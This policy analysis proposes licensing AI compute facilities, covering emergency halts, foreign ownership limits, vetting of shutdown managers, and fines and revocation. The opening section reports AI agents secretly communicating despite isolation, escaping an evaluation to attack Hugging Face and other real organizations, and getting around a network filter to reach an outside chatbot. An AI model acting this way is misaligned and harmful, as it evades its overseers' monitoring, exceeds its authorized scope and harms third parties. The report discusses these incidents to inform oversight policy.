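OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20. The next day, it announced that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI therefore had no reason to use a shutdown system, however fast, until a week after the attack ended.

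The delay came from poor monitoring. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and that about 700 joined the attack. A rule that agents must not communicate, with an alarm when they do, might have stopped the attack before it reached Hugging Face, whereas a loss-of-control trigger that depends on the victim's complaint would have been too late.

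A licensing authority could have shortened the second half of the delay. Once Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the authority could have told every licensed operator to search its records of outgoing connections from those three days. The search would have produced many false leads, since AI developers connect to Hugging Face all the time, and it could have failed if the agents had gone through other hacked machines. But there are few operators to ask, and a search could have started four days before OpenAI found the answer.

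By July 20 the attack was over, so the reason for a halt was the risk of another attack. Isolating the machines that ran the cyber evaluation would have addressed that risk and preserved the evidence. Switching off OpenAI's other services would have added little unless investigators found the agents there too.

The House bill might not have covered the attack at all. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to outsiders and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year, so it wouldn't cover an unreleased model. Homeland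 Security could change some of these definitions by rule.

The attack probably influenced the bill's timing more than its text, since the copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. Critics in Reason call the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the attack. On August 6, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it this year, according to a report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Otherwise, the bill lapses in January 2027.

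Anthropic's own incidents took longer to surface. After the Hugging Face attack, the company checked its past evaluations, and on July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI handled the September 20 event better, stopping a training run after an agent in it got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Under the five triggers, the agent's actions would count as failed security and perhaps as loss of control, and stopping only that job was the right first response.

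None of the five triggers clearly covers the June directive against Fable 5. The concern was that users could misuse the model, and no one had reported that Anthropic had lost control of it. A halt over misuse would need a separate test, such as evidence that a flaw in the model gave users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere.

### Halts that the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents without being ordered to. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on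 August 31.

After the September 20 event, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web access. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

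These pauses were probably broader than any a regulator would have ordered on the same evidence. The companies could act on private test results without having to justify the decision in court. They also chose the scope and decided when it was safe to restart, whereas Peach Bottom's owner had to convince the NRC. A long voluntary pause is hard to sustain because each week of it benefits any rival that is still training.

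A license could require operators who pause work for safety reasons to tell the authority within a day and explain why. It should not penalize the pause itself or automatically turn it into a formal halt, because either would make operators hesitate to pause.

### Who decides, for how long and at whose cost

Under the House bill, the Homeland Security secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Involving so many officials guards against a rash order but could take hours. A license could instead let one senior official on duty immediately order the mildest effective step, and require the head of the authority to approve any longer measure.

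How much evidence an order needs should depend on its length. A halt is worth its cost if:

chance that it prevents the harm × size of the harm > cost of the halt

At the earlier figure of $460,000 per idle hour for a 500 MW site, the minimum chance works out as follows.

| Length of halt | Cost of idle chips | Minimum chance, $1 billion harm | Minimum chance, $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
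| 1 hour | $0.46 million | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 3 days | $33 million | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| 14 days | $155 million | 15% | 0.15% |
| 90 days | $994 million | 99% | 1% |

These costs exclude customers' losses, which could be far larger at a site serving the public, and nobody can estimate the chances precisely. The table still supports allowing an early halt on limited evidence and requiring more evidence to continue it as time passes. For example, the duty official's order could expire after three days. The head of the authority could extend it to 14 days with written reasons, and after that only an independent judge could renew it.

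The House bill has no such limits. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Meanwhile, the order would stay in force unless the court intervened, and the bill sets no end date or conditions for restart. The British amendment sets no end date for a shutdown either, but the minister would have to explain the shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

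Each time the authority extends a halt, it should state what the operator must do to restart. After a loss of control, the operator might have to find the cause, fix it and repeat the failed test in front of inspectors. The authority should also have a deadline for checking the work, so that slow inspections don't prolong the halt.

The House bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order, while the British amendment would let the High Court award it in some enforcement cases. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts don't treat every temporary ban as a taking. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

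The government should compensate an operator for the direct costs of a halt if a judge later finds that the order lacked adequate evidence and the operator had kept proper records. For a three-day halt at the 500 MW site, those costs would be about $33 million. This would be fairer than full compensation for every halt, which would make officials too cautious and would pay operators whose own carelessness caused the alarm. It would also be fairer than no compensation, which would let officials make expensive mistakes at no cost to the government.

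## Foreign ownership limits and fit-and-proper tests

A halt order works only if the people who receive it obey. A manager willing to obey may answer to a board that a foreign government appointed, and even a wholly American company may have dishonest or incompetent managers. The licensing authority therefore has to check separately whether a foreign state could control the operator and whether the operator's owners and managers are honest and competent.

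Staff background checks don't stop a controlling owner from obtaining model weights, because the owner can replace vetted employees or order them to copy the weights. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US telecommunications companies, similarly warns in *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) that an adversary government controlling a licensee could access, disrupt or misroute communications.

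### How US regulators treat foreign owners

The Atomic Energy Act has the bluntest rule, which forbids the NRC to license a reactor if it knows or has reason to believe that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant. The rule ended a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner pulled out and left the French company EDF as the only applicant, according to K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026).

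Congress relaxed the ban on foreign ownership of nuclear reactors in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists India and 36 OECD members as countries whose governments, companies and citizens may now own a reactor licensee. Turkey, also an OECD member, is excluded because its defense procurement agency was under US sanctions. Even for a listed country, the NRC must first find that the license would not harm national security or public safety. The rule took effect on July 7, 2026. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it does not settle how the NRC will treat owners that include investors from unlisted countries.

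Defense contractors face a more flexible test. *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, applies to a company if a foreign interest could direct its management in a way that exposes classified information, even if that interest has never used the power. The company can't get a security clearance until it fixes this. The standard remedies depend on how much power the owner has. *Mitigation Agreements*, published by DCSA, the Pentagon's industrial security agency, gives examples.

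| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No board seat (for example, a 10% stake) | Board resolution | The company certifies that the owner will have no access to classified information |
| Board seat without control (for example, 25%) | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats and stays out of classified matters |
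| Control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three cleared US citizens with no ties to the owner cast its votes |

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner's directors help run the business but take no part in sensitive decisions. A proxy board restricts the owner much more, though the owner must still approve a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of major assets. For a compute facility, the agreements would have to cover model weights, customer files and the shutdown controls instead of classified information.

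In telecommunications, a licensee needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before foreigners hold more than 25% of the equity or votes in its US parent company. The FCC can allow up to 100% unless it finds this would be against the public interest. Since 2020, a committee of government agencies has reviewed the security risks. It can recommend that the FCC refuse an application or attach conditions, and it can review existing licenses.

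The FCC adopted a tougher rule for foreign adversaries, including China and Russia, in January 2026. Under the rule, a holding of 10% or more normally counts as control, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026). A licensee that disagrees must provide "clear and convincing evidence". Licensees under adversary control must disclose every holder of 5% or more and diagram the ownership chain. The rule took effect in June, but the reporting duty had no compliance date yet, according to *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9*.

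The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign investments in American businesses, whether or not those businesses need a license. Its rules, in the eCFR's *Control*, define control by what an investor can decide. A 7% stake counts as control if it includes the right to terminate the company's significant contracts, while a 20% stake does not if the investor irrevocably promises to stay passive. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

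In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency miner with majority Chinese ownership, to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove its mining equipment. MineOne had bought the land almost two years earlier without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which learned of the purchase from a member of the public. A license would have required the company to disclose its owners before it began operating.

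### Two ways to count the same stake

Suppose a license limits any foreign state to a 25% stake in a compute operator. A foreign state fund owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 30% of the operator.

One method multiplies the fund's 51% share of the holding company by the holding company's 30% stake, which gives 15.3% and is under the limit. Under the other method, the authority counts the full 30%, which is over the limit, because the fund can outvote the holding company's other shareholders and so decides how the whole stake votes.

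Both answers are correct. The fund receives 15.3% of any dividend that the operator pays and the holding company passes on, while it has 30% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. The FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020) uses multiplication for equity and attribution for votes. CFIUS also attributes through control when it measures a government's voting interest, according to the eCFR's *Substantial interest*.

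A foreign ownership limit is easy to evade if the regulator calculates indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes at each level. If a fund owned 51% of one company, which owned 51% of a second, which owned 51% of the operator, the fund could control the operator, but its calculated stake would be only 13.3%.

Attribution has a weakness too, because the result jumps at 50%.

| Fund's share of the holding company | By multiplication | By attribution |
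|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15.3% | 30% |
| 49%, without control | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Selling two percentage points would halve the fund's counted stake, but the fund might still control the holding company if the other shareholders were small and scattered. The FCC addresses this by counting the full stake wherever there is actual control, whatever the percentage.

A compute license should use attribution to calculate foreign ownership, since the danger comes from voting power. It also needs a separate test of investors' rights, like the one CFIUS uses, because an ownership limit alone would miss a 7% investor who can veto hiring. The license could require operators to report stakes of 5% or more, the level Singapore chose, along with any investor's right to appoint directors or block decisions.

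Foreign ownership is harder to calculate when investors hold their stakes through funds. Under FCC rules, an investor in a partnership who isn't properly barred from managing it is treated as holding all of the partnership's votes. Such an investor with 2% of a fund that owns 30% of an operator would count as holding 30% of the operator's votes. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio* (2026) explains that such a figure indicates potential influence and is not a finding of control. The authority should likewise treat the figure as a reason to read the partnership agreement.

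### Checking owners and senior managers

In the United States, anyone who wants to take control of a bank must give its federal supervisor 60 days' notice. Control means holding 25% of a class of voting shares or having the power to direct the bank's policies, and supervisors often presume that a buyer with 10% has control. The supervisor can object if the buyer's finances might endanger the bank, the buyer withholds information, or the buyer or its proposed managers lack competence, experience or integrity. The deal can go ahead unless the supervisor objects before the deadline, which the supervisor can extend.

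A compute license could copy this procedure for stakes of 10% or more. Singapore's operators report a new owner after the purchase, when the owner may already have seen the site's security plans.

The United Kingdom goes further in vetting individuals. Since 2016, its banks have had to name a senior manager for each key area of the business and give regulators a written statement of that person's responsibilities. Before the manager can start, a regulator must approve their honesty, integrity and reputation; their competence and capability; and their financial soundness. The bank must check at least once a year for grounds to withdraw the approval.

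If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager, but only if it proves that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It can also withdraw approval or ban someone from the industry, subject to appeal to an independent tribunal.

The case closest to a data center is TSB, a British bank whose customers lost access to their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in April 2018. In April 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourced work. The regime made it clear who was responsible, but a compute authority would need the power to suspend a manager much sooner than five years after a failure.

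### The person who can order a shutdown

A compute license could require the operator to name a shutdown manager, who answers for the site's ability to carry out a halt order, and enough approved deputies to have one on duty at all times. The terms might read as follows:

- The shutdown manager can stop any job, cut any link and power down the site without permission from the chief executive, the board, an owner or a customer. The rule that two people must approve a power cut still applies, but the second person must also be on site and approved.
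- Before approval, the candidate leads a live shutdown test at the site and passes an exercise in which the first method fails.
- The candidate discloses criminal convictions, findings by regulators, serious debts, paid work for foreign governments, and investments in the operator's customers and rivals.
- No part of the manager's pay depends on how busy the chips are or when a model is released.
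- The manager tells the authority within 24 hours about a failed test or any attempt to interfere with a halt.
- The operator rechecks the manager's fitness each year. If it dismisses the manager, it tells the authority why within a day, and an approved deputy takes over.
- The authority can suspend the manager immediately for dishonesty or a failed test, with written reasons and a quick appeal.

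The rule about dismissals matters most. Without it, an owner could fire a manager for obeying the authority and call it a restructuring.

Proxy holders must be US citizens who live in the United States. A shutdown manager should live near the site. Requiring the manager to be a citizen would exclude many capable engineers and seems justified only where a foreign owner already has substantial influence.

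### Foreign money in current projects

When OpenAI announced its Stargate data center venture in January 2025, it named four initial equity funders: OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank would have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son would be chairman. The announcement did not give the size of the stakes.

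Under the NRC's country list, SoftBank could own a licensee outright, subject to the security finding, but MGX could not, because the United Arab Emirates isn't in the OECD. Yet SoftBank probably has more influence over Stargate than MGX does. CFIUS counts power over budgets and major spending as a sign of control, and SoftBank's "financial responsibility" for the venture could easily include both. The authority would need to see the venture's contracts to judge whether it does.

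A license would also have to specify which company is the operator. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it. Mubadala Capital, part of another Abu Dhabi state investor, co-led Crusoe's $1.4 billion funding round in October 2025. One of these three companies would have to hold the license, and its shutdown manager would need contractual power over the others' equipment.

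The same month, a group that included MGX, BlackRock and its infrastructure arm agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. State investors from Kuwait and Singapore backed one of the buyers, a fund partnership. Neither country is on the NRC's list. Under CFIUS rules, an investor with 49% of such a partnership does not control it if the managing partner makes every important decision, but does if the investor can veto major investments.

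Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl, an American firm, own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the site, so it would presumably hold the license. A limit on the license holder's shareholders would then not cover the owners of the buildings. Part of the project's funding came from bonds sold to PIMCO, an American asset manager owned by the German insurer Allianz.

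Foreign banks lend to these projects too. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two Japanese banks and a French one were among those arranging an $18 billion loan for a New Mexico data center linked to Oracle. Lenders have no votes, but a loan contract may let them take over a project or sell its equipment after a default. According to Holland & Knight (2024), when a defense contractor has foreign debt, a board resolution may be enough to address the risk of foreign influence, and the government can also require changes to the loan. A compute license should let lenders collect their money but require the authority's approval before they replace the operator or sell the chips.

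Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI, which then merged into SpaceX in February 2026. At the values reported for the merger, Humain's stake was about 0.24% of the combined company. No ownership threshold would cover a stake that small, and none should. Humain's separate agreement to build a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with xAI probably gives it more leverage than its shares do.

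### What strict limits would cost

At the earlier estimate of $45,000 per chip, a 1,000 MW site with 700,000 chips costs about $31.5 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it and a state fund supplied 30%, banning the fund would leave a gap of about $9.5 billion. Capping the fund's share at 25% would leave a gap of about $1.6 billion. Requiring a proxy board would leave no gap if the fund accepted the arrangement, but many investors wouldn't, since they would be paying billions for a company they couldn't influence.

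A total ban on foreign ownership could send investment to sites abroad, where the license would not apply. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the old rule on foreign ownership of reactors amounted almost to a blanket ban on majority ownership and held back investment. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but the Calvert Cliffs case supports its point.

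Reviews need not take long. CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions in 2025 within its first 30 or 45 days, according to the Treasury Department. Making sure that investors meet their conditions afterwards is harder. At the end of the year, CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and agencies had made 40 site visits, or about one for every six sets, according to Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025*. Regular inspections of compute facilities could also check compliance with these conditions.

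The best compromise is probably to bar adversary states from holding stakes of 10% or more or any special rights, and to review everyone else's large stakes individually. Allied investors could get a fast decision if they accepted standard terms. Gulf funds are the hard cases, because they are rich and their governments have close ties to both the United States and China. Limiting them to passive stakes, with no board seat or site access, would bring in most of their capital at modest risk.

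Discretion over which foreign owners to approve invites favoritism. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel on national security grounds. In June, President Trump allowed the purchase after the companies gave the government a "golden share" with veto rights, including over changing U.S. Steel's name. The buyer and its country were the same, and a company's name has little to do with security. A rival could also reasonably doubt that the administration would judge MGX impartially, even if MGX's dealings with a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family had no effect on policy. In May 2025, that company, World Liberty Financial, announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment.

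"Fitness" is an even vaguer standard than national security, and a president could use it to punish a founder who had criticized him. The law should limit the evidence to specific facts, such as fraud convictions, lies to a regulator, concealed owners and failed shutdown tests, and exclude political opinions. Career officials should make the decision by a deadline and publish their reasons, except for classified details. A rejected applicant should get to see the unclassified evidence, as a federal appeals court required of CFIUS in 2014, and be able to appeal to a judge who can overturn the decision.

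## Fines, suspension and revocation

An operator can pass every check on its owners and managers and still break its license conditions later. The licensing authority therefore needs sanctions ranging from a request to fix the problem to closure of the site, and most regulators start with the milder ones. In October 2026, the NRC proposed a $36,000 fine for Acuren Inspection, which it licenses to examine industrial equipment with radiation. According to *NRC Proposes $36,000 Civil Penalty Against Acuren Inspection* (2026), inspectors had found four violations in Alaska, including skipped radiation surveys. The NRC considered the company's written reply and the corrections it had made before proposing the fine, and gave it 30 days to pay, dispute the fine or ask for a neutral third party.

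The table lists the usual sanctions from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Usual legal test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Evidence that the operator broke a requirement | NRC inspectors' four findings against Acuren (2026) |
| Corrective plan | A finding that needs more than a quick repair | The Federal Aviation Administration gave Boeing 90 days to plan better quality control (2024) |
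| Public order | An unsafe practice, or a breach of a law or written condition | A bank regulator ordered Citibank to fix its risk controls (2020) |
| Fine | A violation, with higher maximums for recklessness or intent | The FCC fined AT&T $57 million over customers' location data (2024) |
| Limit on customers or capacity | Serious problems that growth would make worse | The Federal Reserve froze the size of Wells Fargo (2018) |
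| Suspension | A danger to the public, or a serious breach that the operator might fix | California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars (2023) |
| Revocation | A serious breach, or facts that would have justified refusing the license | The FCC revoked China Telecom Americas' authorization (2021) |
| Criminal charges | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually of a knowing or willful violation | TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money (2024) |

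Regulators can combine these steps or skip some. Citibank's regulator fined the bank $400 million on the day it issued the order, and another $75 million in 2024 because the bank was too slow to fix the problems. California suspended Cruise with immediate effect after deciding that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

A limit on customers or capacity would be easy to apply to a compute facility. The authority could bar the operator from taking new customers above the reporting threshold, or lower the critical IT load at which the site may run and check compliance on the utility's meter. Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts while a similar limit stopped the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size, about $1.95 trillion in assets, for more than seven years.

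The licensing law must authorize every sanction the authority might need, because 5 U.S.C. 558, part of the general law on federal agencies, allows only sanctions "authorized by law". An NRC rule on storing spent nuclear fuel, *Modification, revocation, and suspension of license* (Code of Federal Regulations), lets the agency suspend or revoke a license "in whole or in part". The same wording in a compute law would let the authority close one hall and leave the rest of the site running.

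### Notice and a chance to comply

Section 558(c) requires federal agencies to warn a license holder in writing before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke its license. The warning must state the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and the holder must then get an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". An operator accused of failing a shutdown test could show that the test was faulty, or repair its breakers and pass a new one.

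The exceptions for willful violations and public safety apply to revocation too. Without the exception for willful violations, an operator could deliberately break a rule at very little risk and comply only after an inspector noticed.

The holder may have a right to a hearing even when an agency skips the warning. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to hold one if anyone whose interests are affected asks for it. Such hearings can be slow. The NRC has adopted faster schedules for cases that begin on or after December 3, 2026, but those schedules don't cover enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

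Under section 558(c), an operator that applies for renewal on time keeps its license until the agency decides, so an authority can't avoid this procedure by letting the license run out.

### How China Telecom lost its authorization

The FCC first authorized China Telecom's parent company to carry international calls and data in 2001. In 2007, the American subsidiary promised the US government that it would protect customers' records, and the FCC made keeping that promise an express condition of the authorization.

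In April 2020, the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorization. The FCC asked the company to explain why revocation proceedings should not begin, and the company answered with a 72-page brief. The FCC opened the proceedings that December, took public comments and received another 62 pages from the company. It revoked the authorization in November 2021 and ordered the company to stop the affected services by January 2022.

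The FCC acted because the Chinese government could control the company and use its network to spy on or disrupt American communications, and because the company had broken its promises. The company stored some US records abroad in 2013 and 2014 but didn't tell the US government until 2016, and in 2021 people in China could still access US records through a shared database.

In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected China Telecom's requests for a live hearing, access to the government's evidence and a further chance to comply. The judges weighed the company's interest, the chance that more procedure would prevent a mistake, and the government's interest in security. A live hearing helps most when someone has to decide which witness is telling the truth, but China Telecom did not dispute who owned it or what its network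 could do.

The company also lost its argument under section 558(c). The court found no good answer to the FCC's claim that the public safety exception applied, and it found that the company had already had several chances to propose a remedy. No remedy could change its ownership. The court also said that the FCC did not have to wait for an attack before acting. The court based its decision only on unclassified evidence, although the judges checked the classified files for anything that would help the company.

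The Ninth Circuit upheld a similar revocation in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one judge dissenting. This second decision is useful because the D.C. Circuit had cited a doctrine of deferring to agencies' readings of the law, which the Supreme Court abandoned in June 2024.

A compute authority could probably use the same written procedure against an operator that came under the control of a hostile state. It probably couldn't use it for a claim that a manager had faked a shutdown test, because the manager's honesty would be in dispute. The procedure is also slow. The FCC took 19 months from the recommendation to the revocation, long enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips to complete about 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Revocation therefore can't replace the power to order an emergency halt.

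### Nuclear and bank enforcement powers

Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can revoke a license if the operator made a material false statement in the application, fails to run the plant as the license requires, or breaks the Act or the NRC's rules. It can also revoke a license over newly discovered conditions that would have justified refusing it. A compute law should copy this last ground, since an operator can become unsuitable without breaking any rule, for example if a foreign state buys its parent company.

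Federal bank regulators get most of their powers from 12 U.S.C. 1818. These are more finely graded than the NRC's, especially for fines.

| Power | NRC | Federal bank regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | Can take effect at once | Can take effect at once, but the bank has 10 days to ask a court to block it |
| Fine | One maximum per violation per day | Three maximums, rising with recklessness, intent and the harm or gain |
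| Action against individuals | Can ban them from licensed work | Can remove them and ban them from banking |
| Ending the business | Revokes the license | Can end deposit insurance; separate laws cover closing the bank |
| Taking control | Can operate the plant, with compensation | Can appoint a conservator or receiver under separate laws |

The U.S. Code sets the NRC's basic maximum fine at $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have raised it to about $370,000. A bank that knowingly breaks the law and causes a substantial loss or makes a substantial gain can be fined up to about $2.5 million a day or 1% of its assets, whichever is less. These limits did not rise in 2026. The White House told agencies to keep their 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the price data needed to adjust them, according to Radio Ink's *White House Freezes FCC Penalties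 at 2025 Levels* (2026).

Some steps against a weak bank are automatic. In 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings institutions stay open and lose more money, Congress tied specific consequences to falling capital. A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its shareholders if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. The table shows a simplified version of the rules, based on capital as a share of total assets. Banks must also pass tests that give riskier assets more weight.

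| Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | None |
| 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Below 4% | Must submit a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and limit growth |
| Below 3% | Regulator must take further steps, such as making the bank raise capital or replace managers |
| 2% or less | Regulator normally appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

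A compute license could attach similar steps to a failed shutdown test. The operator might have 14 days to submit a repair plan, lose 20% of its permitted capacity if it had not passed a new test after 30 days, and face suspension after 90. Officials would find it harder to treat a powerful company leniently, and the operator would know exactly what penalties a delay would bring.

Automatic sanctions depend on accurate measurement. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until shortly before it failed in March 2023, because its official capital did not reflect large losses on its bonds. A shutdown test that inspectors watch is harder to distort than a bank's accounts, but many other license conditions, such as good security, have no single number that could trigger a sanction.

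### Who decides whether a company must pay

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. Courts with juries traditionally handled fines meant to punish, and the case closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim.

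The ruling put many other agencies' fines in doubt. AT&T and Verizon used it to challenge the FCC's fines over location data, which totaled nearly $200 million across four carriers. In 2025, one appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the fines against the other three carriers. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC.

The FCC won because its fines are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the SEC could collect its penalties by taking part of a person's wages, but the FCC has no power to collect anything. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has to sue it within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with this reasoning but would have returned the carriers' money because they had paid believing they had to.

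Congress could copy this system for a compute license. To stay close to the FCC model, the law should impose no interest on an unpaid fine and no penalty for refusing to pay. It should also bar the authority from using the unpaid fine against the operator in other proceedings. That restriction would complicate license renewals, though the authority could presumably still rely on the violation itself by proving it again.

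The system would also make the authority depend on the Justice Department, which might decline to sue because it lacked staff or had other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring such cases itself. Another option is to let the accused company choose between the agency's procedure and a court.

The legal position of the NRC's fines is less clear. The Atomic Energy Act also leaves collection to a lawsuit by the attorney general, but it does not expressly provide for a new trial on the facts. Bank fines seem more open to challenge because the statute bars courts from reconsidering a final fine in a collection case. They may survive if courts treat bank regulation as one of the historical exceptions to the jury right. Suspension and revocation are probably safer because their main purpose is to stop unsafe operation, and *Jarkesy* depended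 heavily on the fine being punitive.

### How large a fine has to be

A company that weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule only if breaking it would cost more on average than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker analyzed crime this way in 1968. In its simplest form, the condition for deterrence is:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose an undeclared training run would be worth $200 million to an operator, roughly the hardware cost of 18 days of computing at the 500 MW site. If the authority has a one-in-four chance of detecting it, the penalty must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.25, or $800 million, to deter the run. Any profit the operator has to give back counts toward that total.

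The necessary penalty depends on the chance that the operator will actually have to pay. If the Justice Department won only half of the cases that the authority detected, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion. If an operator expected to pay five years later and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the penalty would need to be about $1.3 billion instead of $800 million. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would lower the necessary penalty from $800 million to $250 million. Spending more on inspectors and meters is therefore a good alternative to very large fines.

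Few existing maximums come close to these amounts. The table compares them with the income of a developer that earns $50 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | About $370,000 per violation per day | 4 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| US banking law, top level | About $2.5 million per day | 26 minutes |
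| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |

The NRC's maximum daily fine is also less than the $460,000 that the 500 MW site loses in one idle hour, so an operator could treat it as an ordinary business expense. Only the EU's maximum would exceed $800 million for this developer, because it grows with revenue, as Singapore's main cap does.

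It would be better to base the maximum fine on the gain from the violation. US criminal law already lets courts fine an offender twice the gain, but if operators weigh the gain against the expected fine, this deters them only when the chance of punishment is above 50%. If the chance is one in four, the maximum would have to be more than four times the gain. Not every violation is calculated, and an operator that carelessly leaves a door unlocked may respond better to a repair deadline than to a larger fine.

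### Facilities too important to close

Revocation should deter an operator more than any fine, since the 500 MW site cost about $16 billion to build. But if hospitals, banks and government departments depend on the site, closing it would hurt them too, so the operator may conclude that the authority will never revoke the license.

Regulators hold back from imposing the harshest penalties on large companies. TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024. It paid about $3 billion in penalties, and a regulator capped the assets of its US banks at $434 billion, but it kept its charter. Prosecutors have also had reason to be cautious since 2002, when criminal charges destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

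A smaller but certain sanction can deter an operator as well as a large one that the authority probably won't impose. Suppose the operator sees a one-in-twenty chance that the authority would close the $16 billion site after detecting a violation. If closure would wipe out the site's whole value, the operator's expected loss is $800 million. Cutting the site's capacity by 20% for a year would cost about the same in idle chips.

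A partial cut can also spare the public if the license requires training to stop before services that people rely on. The authority would have to prevent the operator from moving the training to another of its sites. It should limit the number of chips as well as the power, since newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

The authority could make the threat of full closure believable again by transferring customers to other operators. Bank regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, reopened it under government control the following Monday and sold most of it to another bank about two weeks later. Transferring computing customers is harder because the new operator needs spare machines as well as money. Other operators are unlikely to have 357,000 idle chips, the number at the 500 MW site, but they could probably take a hospital's records system. Once the few critical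 customers had moved, the authority could close the site with much less harm.

If even those customers can't move, a temporary administrator could run the site in place of the operator. Similarly, section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC keep a nuclear plant running after revoking its license if the public needs the plant. Section 186 lets the agency enter and operate a plant before going through the usual procedures in cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety. The government must pay the owner just compensation in both situations.

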